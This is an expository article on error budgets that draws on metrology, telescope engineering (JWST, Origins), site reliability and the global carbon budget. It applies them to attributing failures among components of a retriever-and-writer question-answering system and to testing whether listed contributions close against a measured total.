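# Error budgets for attributing failures in machine learning systems to components

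## What an error budget is

An error budget is a list of the known sources of error in a system, with an estimate of how much each source contributes and a rule for combining the estimates into a total. Engineers draw one up before they build a telescope to decide how much error each part may have, and again afterwards to compare the total error they expected with the error they measure. If the two disagree, an estimate or the measurement is wrong, or the list is missing a source.

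The same accounting appeals to people who build machine learning systems because many of these systems chain several models together, and a wrong final answer does not show which model caused it. Whether an error budget can identify that model depends partly on how "error" and "cause" are defined.

### Error, uncertainty and failure

People often use "error" and "uncertainty" as near synonyms, but a budget has to keep them apart. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations maintain a common vocabulary of measurement, publishes standard definitions of both. JCGM (2012) defines an error as a measured value minus a reference value. A scale that reads 1,003 g under a certified 1,000 g weight has an error of +3 g. A shopkeeper who weighs a bag of rice has no reference value, so the scale's error on that bag is unknown. JCGM (2008), a guide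 to expressing uncertainty, therefore treats the "error" of a result and the "true value" of a quantity as unknowable.

Uncertainty concerns what one knows. JCGM defines it as a non-negative number that characterises the spread of values one attributes to a quantity, given the information used. If the shopkeeper knows from past checks that the scale's readings vary by about 2 g, a reading has an uncertainty of about 2 g, even on a day when it happens to be exactly right. JCGM also notes that doubt remains after every known or suspected error has been corrected. For example, someone who subtracts the known 3 g offset may still wonder whether it was really 3.4 g.

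Ehrlich's *Terminological Aspects of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* stresses that the guide clearly separates error and uncertainty. The definition of uncertainty is less settled. One proposal for the vocabulary's fourth edition was to define it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement", where the measurand is what one set out to measure. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about two thirds of some 450 respondents at a webinar in July 2025 liked the proposal, but the committee's working groups could not agree on it. The draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), kept the older numerical definition, which is more useful for budgets because uncertainties need numerical values before they can be added. The draft also describes error in terms of reference values, with true values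 as a special case. This suits machine learning, where the reference is often an answer key written by a person.

A failure is an outcome that misses a stated requirement. Metrology has a close equivalent in conformity assessment, the comparison of a result with a specification, which JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) gives as the purpose of many measurements. For example, a shop scale with an error of 3 g passes if the rules allow 5 g but fails if they allow only 2 g. The number of failures therefore depends on a requirement that somebody chose, and two people who choose differently will have different totals to explain. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) traces the failures of models either to a lack of reliability (roughly, poor performance under expected conditions) or to a lack of robustness (roughly, poor performance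 when conditions change). Failures can be sorted by cause in this way only after someone has decided what counts as a failure.

### Three uses of the phrase

A *design budget* divides up permitted error before anyone builds the system. *System Analysis for a high-precision high-accuracy Astrometric instrument for HWO* (2025) gives one for an instrument on the planned Habitable Worlds Observatory that would measure the positions of stars relative to calibration stars. The total permitted error is 0.5 microarcseconds, where a microarcsecond is a millionth of 1/3,600 of a degree. The budget divides this total between errors in locating the centre of each star's image, errors in working out which direction on the sky each pixel corresponds to, and astronomical errors. Each share is an *allocation*, the largest error that a designer permits a component to contribute. The engineers then estimated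 from the bottom up whether the instrument could meet its allocations, leaving the astronomical errors aside.

Designers usually keep part of an error budget in reserve. *Origins Space Telescope Mission Concept Study Report* (2019) allows the telescope 2,255 nm of wavefront error, which is the departure of the incoming light waves from their ideal shape. The study's engineers calculated 1,612 nm for one of the instruments, FIP, and set a limit of 3,007 nm for the telescope and FIP together. They combined the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 2,772 nm. By the same rule, a little over 1,165 nm remains in reserve.

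Allocating an error budget can impose requirements on parts of a system that seem unrelated to the error. *Flowdown of the TMT astrometry error budget(s) to the IRIS design* (2016) reports this for the Thirty Meter Telescope. It assigns each of the budget's assumptions to a subsystem, or to a calibration, observation or data-reduction procedure that had to make it true. At that stage, most of this was recorded in informal spreadsheets. The numbers in early allocations also deserve some caution. *The LUVOIR Mission Concept Study Final Report* (2019), on a proposed space telescope, includes allocations for subsystems that nobody had yet designed or analysed in detail, and warns against reading its values as hard requirements.

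A *diagnostic budget* accounts for error that someone has already measured. Its entries are estimates of how much error each part contributes, whereas the entries in a design budget are limits on how much each part may contribute. A mirror can contribute half of the error allocated to it, or more than its allocation, so the allocation is not evidence of its actual contribution. One set of budgets can serve both purposes over time. According to *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (2023), engineers allocated a portion of the telescope's permitted wavefront error to each subsystem and used the budgets to make design decisions and plan tests, and later to assess how the telescope performed in orbit.

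In *site reliability engineering*, the work of keeping large online services running, an error budget is instead an allowance of downtime or failed requests. A table in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) shows that a target of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Real Python's *error budget* gives the current usage as 1 minus the agreed target, which is about 40 minutes over four weeks at 99.9%. Google's *Embracing Risk* favors counting requests. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% can fail 250 a day. If a team has a quarterly target of 99.999% and one problem causes 0.0002% of its queries to fail, that problem uses 20% of the quarter's budget. Developers may release new features while some budget remains.

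This is a sensible way to settle arguments between people who want to ship and people who want stability, but it does not need a list of error sources. Google notes that a network outage also reduces the allowance, even though the developers had no part in it. For tracing failures to components, the diagnostic budget matters most, but the design budget also matters because it often supplies the first draft of that list of sources.

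### A retriever and a writer

For example, a small question-answering system has two *components*, parts that engineers can examine, change or replace separately. A retriever searches a collection of documents and picks a few that look relevant to the question. A writer, which is a language model, reads those documents and composes an answer. The builders ask the system 1,000 questions, compare its answers with an answer key, and find that 300 are wrong.

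The *total error* is the error of the whole system on a stated task under stated conditions, measured independently of the contributions. Here it is 300 failures in 1,000, or 30%. Harder questions, a larger collection of documents or a stricter key would have given a different total. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of what users ask, the standard uncertainty of the 30% is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. This does not include uncertainty from mistakes in the key.

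A *contribution* is the part of the total error assigned to a source by a stated procedure. Some sources are not components. An ambiguous question or a bad entry in the answer key can cause an answer to be marked wrong even when the retriever and the writer both worked correctly. The *residual* is the measured total minus the combined contributions. If the measured total is 300 failures and the contributions combine to 270, the residual is 30. If they combine to 320, the residual is −20, and one likely explanation is that the builders counted some failures twice. *Closure* is agreement between the combined contributions and the measured total within their joint uncertainty.

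Suppose one of the builders claims that the retriever causes 40% of the failures, or 120 of the 300 wrong answers. What would make this claim true?

The builder may mean that in 120 of the failures the retriever did not deliver a document containing the answer. That is easy to count, but the writer might have answered some of those questions incorrectly even with the right document. The count also has to be limited to failures, because the retriever will sometimes miss the document on questions that the system gets right, when the writer can answer from its training.

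Or the builder may mean that 120 wrong answers would become right if the writer were given the correct documents. Testing that claim takes an experiment, because inspecting the original answers cannot establish it. A different builder might count the cases in which the retriever made the earliest mistake, which includes every retriever mistake if the retriever comes first in the chain. Another might use a rule to divide up the failures in which both components went wrong, so that part of the 40% depends on the rule chosen.

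These readings are all reasonable, but they may give different numbers. A colleague cannot check the "40%" until the builder names the procedure used to calculate it, which is why the definition of a contribution includes a stated procedure.

### Predicting a total, ranking sources and promising a repair

Even when the procedure is settled, an error budget that is good for one purpose can be poor for another.

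To predict the total error, the builders need an estimate for every significant source and the right rule for combining them. The prediction can be accurate even if some estimates are wrong, because an overestimate for the retriever can cancel an underestimate for the writer. An accurate prediction of the total is therefore fairly weak evidence that any single estimate is right.

Ranking components is a more modest aim. To decide whether to work on the retriever or the writer next month, the builders only need the component with the larger entry to be the one that contributes more. They could leave ambiguous questions off the list and still rank the two components correctly, but they would not learn from the ranking that ambiguous questions matter more than either component.

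A claim about what a repair will achieve is harder to support, because it describes a system that does not exist yet. The Origins budget assigns 1,612 nm of error to the instrument and 2,255 nm to the telescope, for a combined error of about 2,772 nm. A perfect instrument would still leave the telescope's 2,255 nm, so the improvement would be about 517 nm, less than a third of the instrument's entry. Subtracting the instrument's entry from the total is misleading even if every figure is correct, because the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

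The telescope engineers have a formula for how component errors combine. The builders of the question-answering system have no comparable rule for how a bad document and a mistake in writing the answer together produce a wrong answer, so they would have to change a component, run the questions again and count the wrong answers. A perfect retriever is rarely available for this test, and a somewhat better one may fix only the easy misses.

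### Keeping the two sides of the comparison apart

A diagnostic budget is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong, so its builders must estimate the contributions and measure the total independently of each other.

The rule about contributions is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the builders work out that the retriever accounts for 120 of the 300 failures and attribute the remaining 180 to the writer. The entries will add up to 300 however many failures the writer caused, even if half of the failed questions had no answer in any document. This is *closure by construction*, in which the total is guaranteed to match because one entry was calculated as the remainder. Labeling those 180 failures "unexplained" would give the same information without misleading readers.

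The total can also depend on the contributions. Suppose the person grading the answers can see which documents the retriever found and marks an answer wrong whenever the documents look poor. The total of 300 then already includes part of the retriever's supposed contribution. If the contributions add up to the total, that may only reflect how the person grades.

*The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* explains that engineers verified the telescope piece by piece before launch. They used data from subsystem tests to anchor computer models, which predicted performance against many of the system-level requirements. Such predictions are useful, and there may be no good alternative on the ground for a large space telescope. But the predicted total is calculated from the parts, so it has to be checked separately, by measuring the performance of the whole telescope in orbit.

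An error budget is closely related to the *uncertainty budget* of measurement science, which JCGM defines as a statement of an uncertainty, its components, and how they are calculated and combined. The recommendation behind JCGM's guide calls for a complete list of components, with the method used to obtain each value, which is good practice for any budget. However, a laboratory measuring an unknown quantity cannot check its list against a measured total error, because it does not know the true value. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source can lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification, and such an omission can go unnoticed for a long time. By contrast, the builders of the question-answering system have an answer key, so they can measure the total error and notice that a source is missing, provided the key is right.

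## Estimating contributions and adding them up

Measurement scientists have a standard procedure for quantifying error sources and combining them. It comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the guide to expressing uncertainty commonly called the GUM. Engineers use the same arithmetic for errors, replacing each uncertainty with the typical size of the error. This is usually the root mean square (rms), which is the square root of the average squared error.

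### From a model to a ranked list

Suppose a machinist measures a steel bar about half a metre long in a workshop at 25 °C. She wants its length at 20 °C, the temperature at which engineers conventionally state lengths. She begins by writing down how the answer depends on everything that goes into it:

length at 20 °C = average reading + instrument correction − (expansion coefficient × length × degrees above 20 °C)

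She can get most of her list of error sources from this model, because any quantity on the right-hand side could be wrong. The list will still be missing any source she left out of the model, such as a bar that sits at a slight angle in the instrument.

Next she estimates the size of each source. JCGM distinguishes two ways of doing this. A *Type A* evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated observations. If ten readings of the bar have a standard deviation of 6 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), their average has a standard uncertainty of 6/√10, or 1.9 µm. A *Type B* evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. Her certificate gives 2 µm for the instrument. She trusts her thermometer to within 1 °C either way and has no reason to favour any value in that range, so she uses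 the standard deviation of a flat distribution, 1/√3, or 0.58 °C. She treats the expansion coefficient the same way, as 11.5 millionths per degree, give or take 1 millionth.

JCGM treats Type A and Type B evaluations as equally legitimate, though a Type B evaluation can look like guesswork beside a proper set of readings. A Type A evaluation from few readings is less reliable than it looks, because a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%. The labels describe only how someone arrived at a number, so the 2 µm on the certificate may well have started as a Type A evaluation in the calibration laboratory.

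The machinist has estimated some sources of error in micrometres and others in degrees. To compare them, she needs a *sensitivity coefficient* for each source, which is the change in the total error per unit change in that source (the partial derivative of the model). A half-metre steel bar grows by 5.75 µm per degree, so an uncertainty of 0.58 °C in the temperature contributes 3.3 µm.

| Source | Size | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
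|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the bar | 0.58 °C | 5.75 µm per °C | 3.3 µm |
| Instrument calibration | 2 µm | 1 | 2.0 µm |
| Scatter of the readings | 1.9 µm | 1 | 1.9 µm |
| Expansion coefficient | 0.58 millionths per °C | 2.5 µm for each millionth per °C | 1.4 µm |

If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, about 4.5 µm. She can use the ranking to decide where to spend money. Taking a hundred readings instead of ten would reduce the total only to 4.2 µm, while a thermometer twice as good would reduce it to 3.5 µm.

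The ranking also depends on the conditions. The expansion coefficient matters only because the workshop is five degrees too warm. At exactly 20 °C, its sensitivity coefficient would be zero, so even a large uncertainty in how much steel expands would not affect the result.

### Adding 3 and 4

The square root of the sum of squares, also called the *root sum square* or addition in quadrature, is a special case of what JCGM calls the law of propagation of uncertainty:

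u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

Here u is the combined uncertainty, uᵢ is the size of source i, and cᵢ is its sensitivity coefficient. The last sum runs over every pair of sources, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between sources i and j, from −1 to 1.

If two contributions of 3 and 4 are independent and random, their correlation is zero and their total is √(9 + 16) = 5. If their correlation is 0.5, the total is √(9 + 16 + 12), or about 6.1. If they always rise and fall together, their correlation is 1 and the total is 7. Fixed offsets of 3 and 4 also add to 7 if they have the same sign, but if they have opposite signs they partly cancel and leave 1. Anyone who knows the offsets should correct for them, and JCGM's rules assume this has been done.

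Adding in quadrature is right when the errors are independent, because they sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes partly cancel. Plain addition is right when one cause drives both errors in the same direction. JCGM gives an example with ten resistors, each calibrated against the same reference resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. If the ten are connected in series, adding in quadrature gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the reference shifts all ten resistors in the same direction.

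Adding independent errors directly overstates the total and wastes effort. A hundred independent errors of 1 unit each combine to 10 units, but a designer who plans for 100 will demand far better parts than the job needs. People often set the correlations to zero because they have no data on them, but if contributions of 3 and 4 have an unknown correlation, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 7.

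Quadrature can also mislead when the budget describes a single machine. Suppose a machine has two fixed offsets, of 3 and 4, and nobody knows the sign of either. Quadrature gives a total error of 5, but the machine's actual error is either 7 or 1 in size. The 5 is the root mean square over many such machines, half with an error of 7 and half with an error of 1. A manufacturer planning a production line can use that figure, but it may badly mislead a technician trying to find out what is wrong with one machine.

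The law also assumes that the output is roughly linear in each source. The tilted bar breaks this assumption. The sensitivity coefficient for tilt is zero when the bar is straight, so the formula assigns tilt no contribution, yet a tilt of 0.1° adds 0.8 µm to the reading and 0.2° adds 3 µm. Tilt in either direction lengthens the reading, so these errors do not average out. JCGM allows for higher-order terms in such cases.

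### When the output is right or wrong

Neither addition nor quadrature is quite right for a system that either succeeds or fails. Suppose the question-answering system's retriever delivers no useful document on 20% of questions, its writer garbles the answer on 12.5%, and either fault is enough to make the answer wrong. If the faults are independent, both components work on 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of questions, so 30% of the answers are wrong. For any number of independent faults, each sufficient for failure, the probability of failure is

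1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the probability of one fault.

Adding the two percentages gives 32.5%, which is too high because it counts twice the questions on which both components went wrong. The error is small for a few rare faults. Three independent faults of 1% each give a combined failure rate of 2.97%, compared with a sum of 3%. The error grows in long chains. A process with 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of ruining the result, fails about 63% of the time, while the probabilities add up to 100%.

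Adding the contributions of the retriever and the writer in quadrature would give about 24%, which is too low. Quadrature assumes that errors can cancel each other, but a missing document and a garbled sentence do not.

The product rule assumes that faults are independent and that each is sufficient for failure, and learned systems can easily break both conditions. Faults may not be independent, because both components may fail on the same hard questions. The separate fault rates are consistent with any total from 20%, if the writer garbled only answers for which the retriever had already failed, to 32.5%, if the two faults never coincided. A fault may also not be sufficient for failure, since the writer sometimes answers correctly without a useful document. The rule then overestimates the total. No list of separate probabilities captures interactions, where faults do harm only in combination.

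### Machine tools

Machine tool designers have used error budgets for decades. R. R. Donaldson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote a paper called "Error Budgets" in 1980. Knowt's *Error Budgets*, a set of study notes, describes such a budget as a model of the machine in its working environment, expressed as causes and effects. Designers can use it to decide where extra precision is worth the cost and how precise each subsystem has to be.

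The list of error sources starts with the machine tool's geometry. A slide that should carry a tool in a straight line can have six errors: it can stop short or overshoot, shift sideways in two directions, and rotate about three axes. A machine with three slides has 18 of these errors, plus three more because the angles between the slides may not be exactly 90°. Heat, vibration and cutting forces change many of these errors while the machine runs.

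For the rotations, the sensitivity coefficient is a distance. If a slide tips by two millionths of a radian, a tool half a metre from the measuring scale moves by 1 µm, and a tool 5 cm away moves by 0.1 µm. The same slide can therefore be a minor source of error for small parts and the main source for large ones. Alexander Slocum, an engineer at MIT, taught designers to use a matrix for each joint to calculate how a small error anywhere in the machine moves the tool.

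Donaldson also worked on Livermore's Large Optics Diamond Turning Machine, a lathe for cutting large mirrors with a diamond tool. According to *Motion control system for the Large Optic Diamond Turning Machine (LODTM)*, the machine was meant to cut parts up to 64 inches (1.6 m) across with an rms shape error of one millionth of an inch (about 25 nm). The US National Bureau of Standards tested the machine in the field, measuring errors in straightness, squareness and the various motions of the spindle separately (NBS, 1985). But the machine's overall accuracy was beyond existing methods of measurement. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2001), the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, still could not corroborate it in 2001. So, like a laboratory's uncertainty budget, any error budget for the machine has no measured total to check it against.

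### The James Webb wavefront budget

A laboratory bench that imitates the James Webb Space Telescope has an optical error budget small enough to check by hand, though the telescope's own is much larger. *James Webb Space Telescope Optical Simulation Testbed II* (2014) allows the bench 80 nm of wavefront error. The designers assigned 20 nm to imperfections in the optical design itself, 30 nm to the surfaces of the lenses, 34 nm to misalignment and 40 nm to a deformable mirror. These add up to 64 nm in quadrature, well within the limit, but the design would fail if they were added directly, because the total would be 124 nm.

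The bench's budget also uses sensitivity coefficients. The deformable mirror may have 20 nm of error in its surface, but light travels to the mirror and back, so a 1 nm bump changes the light's path by 2 nm. Each lens surface has a coefficient of about one half, so a 24 nm error on one surface contributes about 12 nm, and six such surfaces contribute about 29 nm in quadrature.

Quadrature is reasonable here because the bumps on one surface are unrelated to the bumps on another. By contrast, *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* explains that misalignments of the real telescope's primary mirror segments and secondary mirror can cancel out at a single point in the field of view, so the image there would be good even though both mirrors were out of place. The engineers therefore measured several points across the field before settling on an alignment.

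The requirement for the whole observatory was based on the image quality astronomers wanted, a *Strehl ratio* of at least 0.8 at a wavelength of 2 µm (2,000 nm). At that ratio, the brightest point in a star's image reaches 80% of the brightness that a perfect telescope would give. The Strehl ratio is roughly exp[−(2πσ/λ)²], where σ is the rms wavefront error and λ is the wavelength, so a ratio of 0.8 at 2 µm allows an error of 150 nm.

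The engineers divided the 150 nm into shares, then subdivided those shares. *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (Rigby, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit of 131 nm for the telescope without its instruments. By the quadrature rule, that leaves about 73 nm for the instruments and everything else. Within the telescope's share, the error could change by at most 54 nm over two weeks, which leaves about 119 nm for errors that stay fixed. At the next level down, the engineers separated broad distortions, which small motors behind the mirror segments could correct in orbit, from fine bumps, which only polishing on the ground could remove. Vibration blurs an image without changing the shape of the wavefront, so they converted it into an equivalent wavefront error to include it in the total.

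The allocations changed as the engineers learned what was hard to build. In 2005 the project dropped a separate requirement on image quality at 1 µm. The engineers then tightened the allocation for broad distortions and relaxed the ones for finer errors, which made the mirror-polishing schedule easier to meet.

Some designers give their reserve a separate line in the budget. *The SNAP Telescope*, on a proposed space telescope, lists 18 nm of "manager's reserve" in a budget that totals 43 nm against a limit of 50 nm. For James Webb, much of the margin was built into the estimates. The engineers multiplied their computer models' outputs by *model uncertainty factors*, which increased the predicted errors to allow for flaws in the models. They also assumed bad conditions. *The Design, Verification, and Performance of the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Davis and colleagues, 2023) describes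 analyses in which all six of the spacecraft's reaction wheels, which turn it by spinning, vibrate in phase. Six equal vibrations in phase add up to six times a single one, whereas six independent ones would combine to about 2.4 times.

Rigby and colleagues report that the observatory's wavefront error in orbit was about 30% below the budget's prediction, and usually between 65 and 70 nm in the short-wavelength channel of its main near-infrared camera. STScI's *Optics Performance & Stability*, with data up to May 2025, reports that the telescope's own error has stayed below 70 nm about 90% of the time. The expected error was roughly 100 nm, and the requirement was 130 nm.

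A 30% gap between prediction and measurement is large when errors add in quadrature. If the prediction is 100 nm and the measurement is 70 nm, the measured sum of squares is only about half the predicted value. The difference is equivalent to an independent source of about 71 nm, which is about as large as the measured total.

Part of the gap arises because the prediction was for the end of the telescope's planned life, more than five years after launch, while the measurement came from its first months. The prediction therefore included damage that had not happened yet. Ageing can have a considerable effect. McElwain (2023), in *JWST Stability*, reports that *encircled energy*, the share of a star's light that lands within a small circle, changed by 0.53% over 14 days in a test early in the mission. The estimate for the end of life was 2.4%, and the limit was 3.0%.

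The favourable total also hid an entry that exceeded its requirement. In May 2022 a micrometeoroid hit one mirror segment and pushed the error from fine bumps over its limit, the only lower-level entry in Rigby and colleagues' comparison to do so. The engineers had expected impacts to add 16 nm of error to an average segment over six years, but this one added more than ten times as much to the segment it hit. STScI now considers the impact most likely an outlier.

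### Good for design, poor for diagnosis

McElwain also gives predictions for the beginning of the telescope's life, which allow a fairer comparison. The engineers turned the telescope from its warmest position relative to the Sun to its coldest and measured how the wavefront drifted. The predictions below include the model uncertainty factors.

| Cause of drift | Predicted size | Measured size | Predicted timescale | Measured timescale |
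|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal distortion of the telescope's structure | 14.4 nm | 17.9 nm | 5–6 days | 1.4 days |
| Soft light-blocking covers around the mirror segments | 9 nm | 4.5 nm | 8–10 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Heaters switching on and off | 3.5 nm | 2.5 nm | 240–480 seconds | 224 seconds |

Combined in quadrature, the predictions come to 17.3 nm and the measurements to 18.7 nm, a difference of about 8%. This comparison is rough because the drifts have very different timescales. The individual predictions are much less accurate than their total. The structure drifted about 25% more than predicted, and the covers drifted about half as much as predicted. The predicted timescales for both were also wrong by large factors, which suggests that the models misrepresent how heat moves through the telescope, even where they came close on the size of the drift. *The James Webb Space Telescope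 Mission* gives the prediction for the structure as 17 nm instead of 14.4 nm. With that figure, the predicted size of the drift would nearly match the measurement, but the predicted timescale would still be wrong.

It made sense for the budget to lean towards large estimates, because its purpose was to ensure that the telescope would work and nobody could have repaired the mirrors in orbit. Overestimating the errors would add expense and delay, but underestimating them could have ruined the mission. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* calls the level of conservatism appropriate for a first attempt at such a telescope, though it also says that some of the uncertainty factors turned out to be overly conservative.

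The same caution does harm in diagnosis, because engineers tend to add the most padding to the entries they understand least. Suppose one source really contributes 40 nm and another 30 nm. If the engineers multiply the well-understood 40 nm by 1.2 and the poorly understood 30 nm by 2, the budget lists 48 nm and 60 nm. Someone using this budget to choose what to fix would start with the smaller source.

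Padding can also hide a missing source. If padded entries combine to 100 nm and the measured total is 70 nm, the margin looks comfortable. An unlisted 40 nm source could be part of that 70 nm, but because the padded entries exceed the measured total, there is no shortfall to prompt a search for it.

Explaining why the observatory did better than its budget is also hard. McElwain told SpaceNews' *Spitzer vs. JWST* that the team had positioned the mirrors more accurately than budgeted. Rigby and colleagues credit margins that accumulated throughout the observatory rather than any single factor. Both accounts can be true, but a budget made of upper estimates cannot show how much each part contributed to the improvement.

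The James Webb engineers avoided some of these problems by making two kinds of prediction. Menzel and colleagues explain that the team used worst-case predictions to verify the requirements, and best estimates, based on realistic conditions and the properties of new materials, to predict how the telescope would perform during commissioning. McElwain recommends reconsidering the uncertainty factors case by case and giving more weight to ordinary performance at the beginning of life. A diagnostic budget should use best estimates and state the uncertainty of each one separately.

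## Comparing the sum with the measured total

If every entry in a diagnostic budget is a best estimate with a stated uncertainty, the builders can test the whole list by checking whether the residual is larger than the uncertainties can explain.

### The closure test

Let T be the measured total and S the combined contributions, so that the residual is R = T − S. If the errors in T and S are independent, the uncertainty of the residual is

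u(R) = √(u(T)² + u(S)²)

The builders then calculate the ratio R/u(R). If the list is complete, the estimates are unbiased and the errors follow a normal distribution, this ratio falls outside ±1 about 32% of the time, outside ±2 about 5% of the time and outside ±3 about 0.3% of the time. By convention, people often call a residual significant when the ratio is outside ±2.

Suppose the builders of the question-answering system estimate the fault rates of the retriever and the writer on one set of questions. They predict from these rates that the system will fail on 26% of questions, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points. They then measure a failure rate of 30% on a fresh set of 1,000 questions, with an uncertainty of 1.4 points. The residual is 4 points, about 1.6 times its uncertainty of 2.4 points. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing were missing,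 so it is a reason to look further but not yet good evidence of a missing source.

This calculation relies on the two sets of questions being different. If the builders had used the same questions twice, an unusually hard batch would have raised both T and S. The formula would then need another term inside the square root, −2r·u(T)·u(S), where r is the correlation between the errors in T and S. Without that term, the uncertainty would be too large, and a real gap could be mistaken for chance.

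When errors add in quadrature, a modest gap between the measured total and the combined entries can correspond to a large missing source, as with the James Webb wavefront error. If the measured total is 10 and the entries combine to 8, an independent source would have to contribute 6 to make up the difference, because 8² + 6² = 10².

### Reading the result

A significant positive residual means the measured total is larger than the listed sources can account for. A source may be missing, but the builders may also have underestimated an entry, overlooked an interaction between two sources, or measured the total too high. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a positive residual is a reason to investigate but does not show that any particular component is at fault.

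A significant negative residual means that the listed errors add up to more than the measured total. The builders may have counted some failures under two headings, padded their estimates, or added errors that partly cancel in practice. They may also have measured the total too low, for example with an answer key that accepts wrong answers. A source missing from the list can explain a negative residual only if it offsets some of the listed errors.

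Agreement between the two sides rules out only missing sources that are large compared with u(R). A missing source as large as u(R) pushes the ratio above 2 only about one time in six, and it has to be about three times u(R) to do so five times in six. In the question-answering example, a source that large would cause failures on 7% of all questions. Wide uncertainties therefore make closure easy to achieve but not very informative.

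Even when the uncertainties are narrow, agreement between the sum and the measured total is only weak evidence that the individual entries are correct, because their errors can cancel. If the entries are calculated in a way that forces them to add up to the total, agreement is no evidence that they are correct.

### The global carbon budget

Climate scientists have some of the best-documented experience with these problems. They make budgets for carbon and water instead of errors, but they also check whether the components add up to the measured total.

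*Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere and how much the ocean and the land absorb. The budget has five terms, each with its own method and its own one-sigma uncertainty in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC).

| Term | 2024 | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel emissions | 10.3 ± 0.5 | Data on energy and cement production |
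| Emissions from land-use change | 1.3 ± 0.7 | Three models that track deforestation and regrowth |
| Growth of carbon in the atmosphere | 7.9 ± 0.2 | Measurements at surface stations |
| Ocean sink | 3.4 ± 0.4 | Ocean models and measurements of surface water |
| Land sink | 1.9 ± 0.9 | 22 models of vegetation |

The researchers define the budget imbalance as

imbalance = (fossil + land-use emissions) − (atmospheric growth + ocean sink + land sink)

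The residual for 2024 is −1.7 GtC, allowing for rounding. If one treats the growth of carbon in the atmosphere as the measured total and predicts it from the other four terms, the subtraction is reversed and the residual is +1.7 GtC. The atmosphere gained 1.7 GtC more than the other terms can account for. For comparison, the United States emits about 1.4 GtC a year from fossil fuels.

Although the gap is 15% of the year's emissions, it is not statistically significant, so by the usual convention the budget still closes. If the five uncertainties are independent, they combine to 1.3 GtC, and the gap is about 1.3 times that. The paper's abstract gives a larger uncertainty for the land sink, ±1.1 GtC, which would raise the combined uncertainty to 1.5 GtC and lower the ratio to about 1.2.

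The ratio is reliable only if the uncertainties used to calculate it are, and two of them look doubtful for 2024. The ±0.9 GtC on the land sink is the spread among the 22 vegetation models, so it does not include errors that the models share. The tropics had drought and fires that year, but only eight of the models include any form of forest demography, and few explicitly represent trees dying of drought. Friedlingstein and colleagues also compare the models with satellite-based fire records and find that they underestimated the extra carbon from fires in 2024 by about 0.2 GtC.

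The other doubtful figure is the ±0.2 GtC uncertainty on the growth of carbon in the atmosphere, even though this term is the closest to a direct measurement. A separate satellite estimate gives 6.8 ± 0.2 GtC instead of 7.9 ± 0.2 GtC, a difference of about four times the combined uncertainty. The likely reason is that carbon dioxide that tropical land released late in 2023 did not reach many of the surface stations, which sample air near the sea, until 2024. The standard conversion from concentration to tonnes of carbon assumes that the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere instantly.

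With the satellite figures, the 2024 imbalance shrinks from −1.7 to −0.6 GtC, and the 2023 imbalance changes from +0.4 to −0.3 GtC. So a large part of the 2024 imbalance probably came from the measured total, and anyone who assumed the total was right would have blamed the land or ocean models for all of it. *Reduction in Earth's carbon budget imbalance* (Pandey, Chevallier and colleagues, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the typical yearly imbalance in the 2023 edition of the budget to such discrepancies in the growth rate.

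The timing error mostly disappears over longer periods. Growth over ten years is the concentration at the end minus the concentration at the start, so sampling errors in the years between do not affect the average, as the supplement to *Time-varying errors in the atmospheric CO₂ growth rate* explains.

### Sixty-six years of imbalances

From 1959 to 2024, the imbalances add up to about 35 GtC, an average of 0.5 GtC a year. The abstract of *Global Carbon Budget 2025* describes the overall imbalance as near zero, which understates it, although 35 GtC is only 7% of emissions over that period. In individual years and groups of years, the imbalance varies by about 1 GtC in either direction.

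These swings contain information that the average does not. Friedlingstein and colleagues argue that errors in the emissions are unlikely to be the main cause, because emissions do not usually vary this way from year to year. The imbalance has also not grown since the 1960s, although emissions have more than doubled. The large negative values tend to come in years with an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that dries out many tropical forests. This suggests the vegetation models underestimate how much carbon the land loses in those years. A large positive value followed the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991. Haze from the eruption scattered sunlight, which may have helped plants grow, and most of the models do not fully represent this effect.

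A trend in the imbalance can be significant even when its average is not. In *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget*, Friedlingstein, Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined the previous year's edition of the budget. The average imbalance for 2014–2023 was −0.4 ± 1.3 GtC a year, well within its uncertainty. Over 65 years, however, the imbalance had drifted downwards by 0.14 ± 0.04 GtC a year per decade, 3.5 times the uncertainty. A trend can be more certain than an average because a constant error shifts every year's imbalance by the same amount, which changes the average but not the trend.

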